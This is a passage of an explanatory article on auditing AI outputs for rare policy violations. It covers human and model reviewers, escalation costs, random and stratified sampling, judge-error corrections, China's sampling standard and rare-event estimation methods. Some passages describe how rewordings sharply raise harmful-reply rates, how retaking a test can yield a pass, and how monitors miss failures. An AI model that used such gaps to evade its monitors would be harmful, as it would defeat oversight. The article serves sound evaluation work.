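Human reviewers did better than the models when the decision depended on context. Every model classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. Two did the same with a lawn-care company's "grass dealer" video, and none identified a storyteller in a furry costume as children's entertainment. The models were generally worse on videos in languages other than English. However, they correctly classified a clip of a fictional serial killer that the first human reviewer had misclassified.

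The test somewhat favors people. A senior colleague measured the reviewers' accuracy by checking a sample of their work, while the models had to match labels from the same review process. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested, and they probably do better.

The more important limitation for rare violations is that over half of these videos were risky. The human precision and recall imply that reviewers wrongly flagged about 2.4% of the safe videos. If reviewers made errors at the same rates on the flagged outputs in the illustration, they would confirm about 21,800 of the 22,500 violations, but also about 30,000 of the 1.25 million false alarms. Fewer than half of the confirmed violations would be real. Having a second reviewer check those 52,000 outputs would add only 4% to the work, though it would help less if both reviewers tended to make the same mistakes.

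Rarity also affects how people judge. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate further, because a majority vote amplifies an error that most voters make. The reviewers in the illustration would be looking for something rarer, at 1.8% of their queue, although the students in the experiment were not professional moderators.

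Reviewers' tendency to miss rare violations has partial remedies. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells among the unlabelled images at 20% and varied it among the practice images, on which workers received feedback. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when these made up half of the practice images, and also when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no. Correcting the pooled probabilities for the workers' known bias improved the results further. A moderation team could similarly mix known violations into its reviewers' queues, though reviewers would have some extra decisions to make.

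### When to pass a case to a person

A provider can let a model decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person, whether or not the model flagged them. If a review costs *r*, an error costs *e*, and the reviewer is always right, then escalating a verdict lowers the expected cost when the probability that the verdict is wrong exceeds *r* / *e*.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) sets the ratio of review cost to error cost at 0.64. It bases the cost of an error on the business Zefr might lose from its customers, so a review is worthwhile only if the model has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. In the illustration, the ratio for a missed violation is $0.32 / $100, or 0.0032, so a review is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.32% chance of preventing one. The right amount of human review therefore depends heavily on whose losses the provider counts.

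Bachar and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict whether a language model's verdict was correct, using the probabilities the language model gave the possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it had answered that the evidence or the policy was inconclusive. Cases that lack evidence can go to senior reviewers, and cases that the policy does not settle can go to whoever writes it. With GPT-4o-mini judging text, they report a cost of $38, compared with $127 for never escalating and $132 for the best simple measure of confidence. Escalations fell from 331 with the simple measure to 148. On the brand-safety videos, the reported cost fell from $37 to $22, but with two of the other models, Qwen3-14B and Llama, the trained model did no better than the simple measure.

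The reported savings are too large, however, because the cost formula adds a charge for every error that escapes and also subtracts a credit for every error that a reviewer catches. The text test contained 150 errors, and the published accuracy scores imply that 105 of them were among the 148 escalated cases, so 45 escaped. Without the credit, each escaped error costs one unit and each review costs 0.64, for a total of 45 + 0.64 × 148, or about 140 units, compared with 150 for never escalating. That is a saving of 7%, whereas the reported dollar figures imply 70%. On the videos, GPT-4o-mini made only 45 errors, and the 80 reviews alone cost 51 units, so never escalating would have been cheaper.

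The predictor chose cases well. In the text test, the simple measure needed 331 reviews to catch 117 errors, which is far more expensive on either count. But whether escalation reduces costs at all depends on the cost ratio. As the ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the range Bachar and colleagues considered, the plain count for text goes from a 31% saving to a 19% loss. They acknowledge that real costs vary with the severity of the error and the reviewer's expertise, and that the predictor needs examples with human verdicts to learn from.

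Providers that cannot put a price on harm can limit the error rates instead. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) uses two thresholds. The system allows posts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one and sends the rest to people. The chosen pair minimizes human review while allowing at most 5% of hateful posts and flagging at most 10% of non-hateful ones. Those limits may suit a small forum, but a large service would need a far stricter limit on false flags, because 10% would permit 250 million wrongly blocked replies a day in the illustration.

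### What cheaper models change

Model prices keep falling, but cheaper automatic checks would save little in the illustration, where they make up 3% of the daily cost at the middle threshold. Using a model to replace most of the human decisions would save much more. Suppose a second, better model checks each flag for one cent, misses 5% of the violations that reach it and wrongly upholds 1% of the false alarms. It would pass on about 34,000 flags, 63% of them correct, which 68 reviewers could handle. If the system blocked only those flagged outputs, the daily cost would fall from $807,000 to about $412,000.

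Nearly 90% of the remaining cost would be harm from misses, which would have risen from 2,500 to 3,625 a day. Making the second model free would save less than $13,000. Lower prices would reduce the harm from misses only if the provider spent the savings on more accurate judgments. The second model may well do worse than assumed here, because the first sends it the confusing cases. For some policies, people also disagree about the right answer. Tonneau and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately on what was hateful, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

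Someone also has to find out how often the models are wrong. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, write in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that automated systems already decide essentially every eligible item unless the law requires a person to do so, and that human effort has moved to measuring the quality of those decisions. Even at 99% precision, about 10,000 of every million removals are wrongful.

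Agarwal and colleagues propose counting successful appeals, a check that needs no new human judgments. In their hypothetical example, a platform aims for at most 3% of its removals to be wrong, but reverses 47,000 out of a million on appeal, or 4.7%. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of those reversals were unjustified. Any wrongful removals that were never appealed would make the true error rate higher. A chatbot provider could similarly count the blocked replies that it later concedes were acceptable. A low count would prove little, though, because most users whose replies are blocked will probably rephrase the question or give up. Appeal reviewers also work from the same policy as the automated system, so if both misread it in the same way, the reviewers' decisions will not reveal the error.

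## Auditing by random sample

Appeals and flags cover only the outputs that a user or program has singled out. To estimate how common violations are among all outputs, a provider or outside auditor can run a sampling audit, in which they judge outputs drawn at random.

### What a random sample shows

Suppose an auditor draws *n* outputs at random and a careful reviewer finds *k* violations among them. The natural estimate of prevalence is *k* / *n*, but chance could make it too high or too low. If the true prevalence is π, the probability of finding exactly *k* violations is

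C(*n*, *k*) πᵏ (1 − π)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* outputs from *n*. This is the binomial distribution. The exact 95% interval, due to Clopper and Pearson, contains every value of π at which a count of *k* or more and a count of *k* or fewer would each have at least a 2.5% chance. For the 27 violations in the Bluesky study's random set, which must have held about 1,000 posts, the interval runs from about 1.8% to 3.9%.

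If the reviewer finds no violations, the estimate is zero, but the true prevalence, π, may not be. A sample of *n* outputs contains no violations with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for π gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3 / *n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The next table shows how many outputs a reviewer must judge, without finding a violation, to conclude with 95% confidence that prevalence is below a given limit. It assumes 500 decisions a day at 32 cents each, as before.

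| Limit on prevalence | Outputs to judge | Reviewer-days | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.6 | $96 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 60 | $9,600 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 5,991 | $959,000 |

These are the smallest samples that could work, because a service passes only if its sample contains no violations. With one violation, the upper limit rises from 3 / *n* to about 4.7 / *n*, and with two, to about 6.3 / *n*. A service whose true prevalence is half the limit would still fail 78% of the time, since its sample would contain 1.5 violations on average. An auditor who expects prevalence to be near the limit therefore needs a much larger sample. Because of the cost of reviewing a sample as large as the one in the last row, researchers have looked for other ways to estimate failures too rare to appear in a sample.

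### Why more traffic hardly matters

The total number of outputs does not appear in these formulas. If the prevalence is the same, a randomly drawn output has the same chance of being a violation whether it comes from a million outputs or a billion. A small total slightly reduces the sample needed, because the sample then covers a noticeable part of it. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 outputs are violations in a set of a million, a reviewer needs about 29,500 acceptable outputs instead of 29,956.

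Like catalog review, auditing therefore becomes cheaper per output as a service grows. An audit that costs $9,600 adds about one cent per output for a service with a million outputs a day, and less than a thousandth of a cent for one with 2.5 billion. But the cost rises with the number of separate figures the provider wants. Showing the same limit for each of 50 languages takes 50 samples.

An audit estimates how common violations are, but it doesn't remove any outside the sample. If 1 in a million outputs is a violation, a system that produces 2.5 billion outputs a day produces 2,500 violations a day. A daily audit of 30,000 outputs would find about one a month.

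### Auditing flagged and unflagged outputs separately

A provider with a filter already knows where violations are likely, so it can run a stratified audit, which samples flagged and unflagged outputs at different rates. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of 1,000,000 outputs. Reviewers judge 200 of the flagged outputs and find 100 violations. They also judge 3,000 of the 999,000 unflagged outputs and find none.

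Half the flagged sample is bad, so the flagged group probably contains about 500 violations, with a binomial interval of about 430 to 570. Reviewers found no violations in the unflagged sample, so the best estimate for that group is zero, but the upper limit from the rule of three is 1 in 1,000, or about 1,000 violations. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from the unflagged group. For both limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each has to be a little looser, and the total could then be as high as 1,800. The filter may have caught anywhere from about a quarter of the violations to all of them.

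Reviewers have to weight the results by the size of each group. Pooling the samples gives 100 violations in 3,200 outputs, or 3.1%, about sixty times the weighted estimate of 0.05%. Each flagged output in the sample represents 5 outputs and each unflagged one represents 333, so one violation in the unflagged sample would raise the estimated total number of violations from 500 to 833.

Judging the remaining 800 flagged outputs would give an exact count of the bad ones in that group, but it would remove an uncertainty of only about 70 either way. Judging another 27,000 unflagged outputs and finding them all acceptable would lower the upper limit on bad outputs in that group from 1,000 to 100. A standard rule in survey sampling makes each group's share of the judgments proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its verdicts. If 1 in 10,000 unflagged outputs were bad, 95%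 of the judgments would go to the unflagged group, close to the split in the example.

### Why an audit must include what the filter passed

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that a provider cannot replace the 3,000 judgments that found nothing with closer study of the flagged outputs. The paper is about tasks such as legal discovery, where a search selects documents for lawyers to read and may leave out relevant ones, but the reasoning applies equally to a filter that misses violations.

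The proof compares two possible worlds with identical flagged outputs. In the second, every unflagged output is a violation. An auditor who judges only flagged outputs sees the same evidence in both worlds, so any limit on missed violations that holds in the second must be high enough to include every unflagged output. Without assumptions about the filter, judging flagged outputs therefore puts no useful limit on what it missed.

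Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also calculate how many unflagged outputs an auditor has to judge. Let the unflagged group contain *N*₀ outputs, and suppose the auditor wants to rule out *m* or more violations among them. The audit may wrongly rule this out with probability at most δ, and it must succeed with probability at least 1 − β when there are no violations at all. Then, when there are none, it must judge on average at least

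(1 − β − δ) × *N*₀ / *m*

unflagged outputs, however cleverly it chooses them. In the example, ruling out 100 or more misses with δ = 5% and β = 10% takes at least about 8,500 judgments. A plain random sample takes about 29,500. A more elaborate method could therefore reduce the work by a factor of about 3.5 at most, unless the auditor is willing to assume something about where the misses are.

In their worked example, a search flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences, and an auditor reads 300 of the other 70,000, chosen at random. If none is relevant, the search has missed at most 853 relevant sentences, with 97.5% confidence. The ordinary binomial formula gives 856, so the size of the set being sampled again makes little difference. The limit rises to 1,287 if the auditor finds one relevant sentence and to 1,668 if the auditor finds two.

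The limits depend on two further conditions. First, the provider must finalize the filter before anyone looks at the audit verdicts. It may use those verdicts to improve the filter, but then it needs a new sample to measure how well the new filter works. Second, the reviewers must recognize violations when they see them. If they catch only a known share *s*, the limit must be divided by *s*. The students who searched for rare cancerous cells missed about half of them, and if reviewers missed the same share of violations, the limit of 1,000 would rise to about 2,000.

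### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Language models can judge far larger samples than people can, but their mistakes do not cancel out. Suppose that 0.1% of outputs are violations, and that a model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs. It flags about 1.09% of all outputs (0.1% × 90% + 99.9% × 1%). An auditor who reported this as the prevalence of violations would overstate it by a factor of about eleven, and judging more outputs would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

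With miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *a*, the share of outputs flagged is *f* = π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*a*. Solving for π gives

π = (*f* − *a*) / (1 − *m* − *a*).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when language models grade other models' answers. The paper shows that an imperfect judge's raw rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. In the example, the raw rate is too high whenever the true rate is below 9.1%, as it is for rare violations.

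The correction is exact if the provider knows both error rates. In practice, the provider has to estimate them from outputs that people have also judged, and small errors in those estimates can greatly change the result. If the false alarm rate is estimated at 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected prevalence is 0.21%, about twice the true value. If it is estimated at 1.1%, the corrected prevalence is negative. Lee and colleagues' interval accounts for this uncertainty and for that of the large sample. By their variance formula, estimating a prevalence of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 1.2 million human judgments. Without the model, the same precision would take about 96,000 human judgments of random outputs.

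Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction can fail when the judge is weak or when error rates measured on one model's outputs are reused for another model. The denominator 1 − *m* − *a*, known as Youden's *J*, is 0.89 in the example, but it approaches zero as a judge approaches guesswork, which greatly magnifies any error in the numerator. Reusing error rates is a problem because a judge's accuracy can differ between models. In a test on biology questions, a judge had a *J* of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's, and using one set of error rates for both produced a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. A provider that updates its generator should therefore remeasure its judge's error rates before comparing the new version with the old.

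### Combining many model verdicts with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference estimates how often people would flag outputs without estimating the model's two error rates separately. The provider has a model judge a very large sample, and has both people and the model judge a small random sample of the same traffic. The estimate is the model's flag rate on the large sample minus the amount by which its flag rate exceeds people's on the small one. If the model flags 1.09% of outputs in the large sample, and flags 0.99 percentage points more than people do in the small one, the estimate is 0.1%. The estimate is correct on average however bad the model is, but its precision varies.

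Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate and of a tuned version called PPI++. The tuned version starts from the human rate and adds only a fraction λ of the difference between the model's flag rates on the large and small samples. Their formulas give the following results for a model that catches 90% of violations, if its own sample is so large that it adds no uncertainty:

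| Prevalence | False alarm rate | Plain version: variance compared with human judgments alone | PPI++: variance compared with human judgments alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1% | 79% lower | 80% lower |
| 0.1% | 1% | ten times higher | 7% lower |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 80% lower | 81% lower |

The method is very useful for common properties, such as whether people prefer one reply to another. For rare violations, it helps only if the judge's false alarms do not greatly outnumber the real violations. In the middle row, PPI++ uses a λ of about 0.08, so the model's predictions have almost no effect on the estimate.

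The same model is much more useful for choosing which outputs people should judge. It flags 1.09% of outputs, and these contain 90% of the violations. If the provider uses about a quarter of its human judgments on the flagged outputs and weights the results properly, the variance falls by 83% compared with a plain random sample, so the provider would need only about a sixth as many human judgments for the same precision.

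*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach with a system that gives each item, as it arrives, a probability of human review. The probability is higher where past verdicts suggest that the model's judgment is uncertain, but every item must keep some chance of selection. Each human verdict is weighted in inverse proportion to that probability, so an item that had a one in ten chance of selection counts ten times. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two chatbots, the system needed about 870 human verdicts to produce an interval ten percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. An interval that wide is precise enough for measuring preferences but useless for measuring a violation rate of 0.1%.

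Dobriban's (2025) review of the field, *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, describes such methods as mainly still in research and not usually part of mainstream products. Regulators have begun with an older, simpler method.

### Acceptance sampling and China's standard

In acceptance sampling, an inspector draws *n* items from a batch and accepts the whole batch if at most *c* of them are defective. Factories have long used this method to decide whether to accept a delivery. An audit that tolerates no violations is the case where *c* is zero.

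The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is China's national standard for the safety of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect in November 2025 and contains several rules of this kind. The last column of the table gives my calculation of the highest error rate that remains plausible, with 95% confidence, after a service has only just passed.

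| What the assessors test | Minimum sample | Requirement | Limit shown by a bare pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies to test questions | 1,000 | at least 90% acceptable | violations below 11.7% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | at least 95% refused | wrongly answered below 7.6% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | at most 5% refused | wrongly refused below 7.6% |
| Training data, for each type of content | 4,000 | at least 96% acceptable | bad items below 4.5% |

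These figures apply to checks by people. The standard also requires checks by software, with the same 90% threshold for replies and a 98% threshold for training data. It applies a stricter rule to some of the training examples that people label. Reviewers sample each batch, and if they find inaccurate labels, the provider must label the batch again. If they find illegal or harmful content, the provider must discard the batch.

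A generator with a true violation rate of 8% passes the test of replies about 99% of the time. At 10% it passes slightly more than half the time, and at 12% about 3% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10%, the test would have to allow at most 84 violations in 1,000 replies instead of 100.

These rates refer to the test questions, which come from a bank of at least 2,000 covering 31 kinds of risk. Ordinary users ask such questions much less often, so a 10% violation rate on the test does not mean that 10% of ordinary replies are violations. The test also examines the model's output before any filtering, so it does not measure what users receive.

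An overall pass rate can also hide a complete failure in one area. The standard lists seven kinds of harm to other people's rights, including defamation and invasion of privacy, and requires at least 20 questions on each. A bank of 2,000 questions that includes only this minimum has 140 questions on these harms, or 7% of the total. A generator that failed every one of them and answered everything else acceptably would almost certainly pass the test of replies.

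A provider could also retake the test. A generator with a 12% violation rate has about a 3% chance of passing on one attempt, but about an even chance of passing at least once in 25 attempts if each uses fresh questions.

### Repeated looks and chosen cases

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. If the auditor instead checks the results after every few outputs and stops as soon as they seem conclusive, each look is another chance to be misled. With five evenly spaced looks, an ordinary test's 5% risk of rejecting a true hypothesis rises to about 14%, and with unlimited looks the test will eventually reject it.

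People who test AI systems often try 10 to 50 cases, picking each one by hand in light of the last. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the share of failures among these cases doesn't show how common failures are overall, because the tester was looking for them.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, deal with both problems by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and, before each verdict, bets that the system is worse than a stated limit. The bets are fair, so the auditor cannot expect to gain if the system meets the limit, and a large gain is evidence that it does not.

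One test used a program that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The limit was 83% accuracy. If the auditor bets that accuracy is 63%, each error multiplies the capital by 0.37 / 0.17, or 2.18, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.63 / 0.83, or 0.76. At exactly 83% accuracy, the average multiplier is 0.17 × 2.18 + 0.83 × 0.76 = 1, so the auditor gains nothing on average. Accuracy was 58% in the program's worst category, where the capital would typically grow by about 18% per verdict and reach 20 after about 18 verdicts.

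The running capital is an e-process. If the system meets the limit, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1 / α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of wrongly failing such a system can therefore declare a failure whenever the capital reaches 20. The guarantee is anytime-valid, meaning it holds however often the auditor looks and whenever the auditor stops.

The auditor may also switch during the audit to whichever group of requests looks weakest, but must draw each case within that group at random. In the clinical test, overall accuracy was 88%, above the limit, but accuracy in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. An automated auditor that did not know the categories still learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

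An audit that finds no fault is harder to interpret than one that finds a fault, so Zhou and colleagues test two hypotheses. The first is that every group above a certain size meets the limit. Rejecting it means that the system has a fault. The second is that this auditor's strategy will settle on a faulty group within a set number of cases. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject the second hypothesis before the auditor has used that many cases.

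How much a passed audit shows depends on the auditor. In simulations with faults planted in a system that answered science questions, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed the faulty system because they had not sampled the cases where the fault appeared. An auditor who knew where the fault was could demonstrate it in 15 to 25 cases. Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming that a system is sound in general after a weak audit.

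Finding a group with many violations does not show how common violations are overall. To estimate the overall rate, an auditor needs random samples from all traffic. An auditor who wants to check the estimate repeatedly as samples come in also needs a confidence interval that stays valid at every check, such as the one Gao and colleagues construct. This interval is wider than an ordinary one at any given sample size, but the auditor can stop sampling as soon as it is narrow enough.

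### Logs, privacy and the choice of sample

An auditor can draw a random sample only from outputs the provider has kept. The State Administration for Market Regulation tells assessors to check a provider's monitoring logs. For models that run on a user's device, it requires the device to keep safety logs and support uploading them or exporting them locally. Neither provision requires a complete record of outputs.

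Gaps in the log limit what an auditor can conclude, for the same reason that unflagged outputs do. If 2% of outputs are missing, an auditor who assumes nothing about them cannot show that prevalence is below 2%, however good the sample is. The missing outputs may well be unusual, for instance if they come from users who have asked the provider not to keep their conversations.

Keeping everything is a privacy risk, and an audit adds to it because strangers read conversations that nobody has complained about. The sample is small, about one in 83,000 for an audit of 30,000 outputs out of 2.5 billion. But reviewers often need the user's request and the earlier conversation to judge a reply, and these may be more private than the reply. Removing names and addresses before review helps when checking most policies, but when checking a policy against disclosing private data, it could remove the violation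 itself.

The provider should not choose the sample if the result is meant to convince outsiders. In one workable procedure, the provider numbers each day's outputs and publishes the total, together with a cryptographic fingerprint of the log that would reveal any later change. After these are published, the auditor draws random numbers and asks for the corresponding outputs. Any output the provider cannot produce counts as a violation, so the provider gains nothing by losing an embarrassing one.

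This procedure would not reveal outputs that the provider never logged. To check for those, the auditor could send requests from ordinary accounts and look for the replies in the log. If 300 such replies are all there, the auditor can be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that less than 1% of outputs are missing, as long as the provider could not tell which accounts were the auditor's.

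## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

At a violation rate of 1 in a million, the largest chatbots would produce thousands of violations a day, but ruling out that rate requires checking about three million random outputs. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate such small risks from far fewer outputs, mostly by generating failures on purpose and then adjusting the estimate to account for that.

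### Rare requests and rare replies

A violation can be rare because few users send the request that causes it, or because the model seldom answers that request badly. If request *c* makes up a share *s*(*c*) of traffic and leads to a violation with probability *r*(*c*), its risk, then prevalence is

π = Σ *s*(*c*) × *r*(*c*), summed over all requests.

A prevalence of one in a million can mean that one request in a million always fails, or that every request has a one in a million chance of failing. In the first case, a single reply to the failing request exposes the problem, and the provider can then block that request. In the second, the provider has no particular request to block, and a tester may need a million replies to see one failure.

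In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) studied rare requests. They drew requests at random, and this was the only source of chance because their small models always choose the most likely next token. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents this work as a possible way to reduce a model's worst-case behavior. Most later work instead starts with a given request and estimates how often the model will answer it badly.

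### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Language models normally pick each token at random, according to probabilities they calculate, so the same request can get many different replies. Safety tests usually look at only one or a few. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 313 plainly harmful requests, such as one for help with a fraudulent email, and used no tricks to get around the models' safeguards. They first took the reply each model gives when it always chooses the most likely token. They then generated 10,000 random replies to each request, about 3.1 million per model, and had a language model judge them all.

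| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures are shares of requests, and the share of harmful replies could be far lower. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply on each try has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 tries.

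The same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to have a harmful reply even if the model never gave one. The judge was probably more accurate than that, because only 17.9% of requests had a flagged reply from Olmo-3-7B. If the judge's errors were spread evenly over the requests, its false alarm rate on that model's replies can't have been much above 2 in 100,000. The rate may have been higher for the other models, because their replies differ.

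### Importance sampling

Generating 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, and it is still too few to measure a risk of 1 in a million. Importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events, reduces the number. The tester draws replies from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weights each one by how likely the real model was to produce it. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the real model gives reply *x*, let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the altered model does, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. From *k* replies drawn from the altered model, the estimated risk is

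(1 / *k*) × Σ [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*), summed over the *k* replies.

The altered model is *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*) times as likely as the real one to produce reply *x*. The weight cancels this factor, so the estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every violation that the real one can.

Suppose the real model gives a harmful reply to some request 1 time in 10,000 and the altered model gives the same reply 20% of the time. Each harmful reply has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. In 500 draws from the altered model, the tester would expect about 100 harmful replies, and the estimate would be 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The estimate would typically be off by about 9% in either direction because of chance. The tester would need about 1.25 million replies from the real model to get an equally precise estimate.

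Real savings are much smaller because a harmful reply can take many forms, and their weights can vary enormously. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if the altered model makes every token 5% more likely, a 100-token reply becomes about 130 times more likely. Angell and colleagues alter the model by adjusting its internal states, and they use a tenth of the requests to find the adjustment that should give the steadiest estimates.

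Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than direct sampling, and could estimate a risk of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, each tested with 20 leading but harmless questions. It helped more with flattery, the rarer fault.

Direct sampling can confirm only the larger of these estimates. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 replies contains about ten harmful ones, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. At a risk far below 1 in 10,000, the same sample usually contains none. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which nobody can check by sampling the real model.

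### How wording changes the risk

Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or trying to evade safeguards. The risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated risk rose from about 1 in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

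The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high, since it may have been highest partly by luck. Angell and colleagues therefore sampled 100 fresh replies from the real models for each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the requests with the original wording and to 61% with the worst rewording. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

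An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a topic. Even if the other 25 wordings of the xenophobia request carried no risk, a user who picked one of the 26 at random would have a 0.7% chance of a harmful reply, thousands of times the risk of the original wording.

### Weighted ensemble sampling

Weighted ensemble sampling draws every reply from the real model, so the tester does not need an altered one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method from physics, where researchers use it to simulate rare molecular events. The model starts many replies at once, and the program pauses them at intervals to group them by how likely they seem to end in a violation. It then copies some replies in the sparse groups that seem riskier and drops some from the crowded groups that seem harmless,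 adjusting the replies' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

For example, suppose the program has 100 unfinished replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and 96 look harmless and 4 look doubtful. It redraws 50 from each group, so each harmless-looking reply now weighs 0.96 / 50 = 0.0192 and each doubtful one weighs 0.04 / 50 = 0.0008. If 5 of the doubtful replies end in violations and none of the harmless-looking ones do, the estimated risk is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.4%. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average.

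It is hard to tell after a few words which replies are doubtful. Liu and colleagues' best versions group replies by the model's internal states at first and by the judge's score later. They tested these on a very small model that writes children's stories, using a story opening that leads to toxic text about 1.2 times in 100,000. Their best version was 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling, while grouping by the judge's score alone was 0.38 times as efficient.

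On the same opening, estimates from Angell and colleagues' method averaged 35% too high, compared with 4% for the most efficient weighted ensemble. But individual runs varied so much that chance could explain the gap. The published spreads also imply that the method was only about 0.63 times as efficient as direct sampling here, compared with 10 to 20 times in their own tests. Its efficiency evidently depends heavily on the model and the kind of failure.

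Liu and colleagues then tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 replies per run. The weighted ensemble came closer to the true risk than Angell and colleagues' method for each of three requests. But for the two with risks of about 2.6% and 3.8%, direct sampling with the same number of replies should have been at least as precise, so these methods are worth using only when failures are rare.

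Weighted ensembles that use internal states have a clearer advantage when a provider changes its policy. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. They then re-estimated the rate from the stories they already had. The ensembles' estimates were within about 2% of the new rate, while the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low. That method's altered model targeted the old definition, so it had produced too few of the milder stories that the new definition included.

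### Failures that the altered model misses

An altered model can miss some kinds of failure even when the definition stays the same. Suppose the 1 in 10,000 risk from the earlier example is split equally between harmful replies written as lists and as stories, but the altered model produces harmful lists 19.9% of the time and harmful stories 0.1%. In about 61% of runs with 500 draws, no harmful story would appear, and the estimate would be around 0.5 in 10,000, half the true risk. In about 30% of runs, exactly one would appear, and its weight would raise the estimate to about 1.5 in 10,000. The estimates are correct on average, but most runs give an estimate that is too low.

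*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual diagnostics can't reveal this problem. A tester normally checks whether a few replies with huge weights dominate the estimate. In a run with no harmful stories, all the weights are nearly equal, so the estimate looks especially reliable.

Yang and colleagues made their altered model by training a copy of the original to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing from the original. They tested the method mainly on whether a particular token appears in a short text, an event whose true probability they could calculate precisely. For tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million, the method used on average over 800 times less computing than direct sampling, even counting the training.

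For more common events, the training uses more computing than it saves. For a sequence of three words with a probability of 2.6 in 1,000, the trained copy reduced the texts needed from 1,156 to 96, but total computing was about 59 times higher than with direct sampling. At a probability of 1.25 in a million, total computing was 35 times lower. The models were small, and a harmful reply is much harder to define than the presence of a word.

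### Scoring the estimates

Some common measures of error for comparing these methods favor underestimates. One is the squared relative error, (estimate / truth − 1)². Yang and colleagues note that it cannot exceed 1 for an underestimate, while a tenfold overestimate scores 81. A method that always reported zero would therefore score better than one that was ten times too high. Measures based on the logarithm of the estimate avoid this problem, but they become infinite when the estimate is zero, as it often is when no failure turns up.

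Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a measure that stays finite. For a true risk *r* and an estimate *g*, it is

∫ (*t* − *r*) / (*t* + ε)^α d*t*, from *t* = *r* to *t* = *g*.

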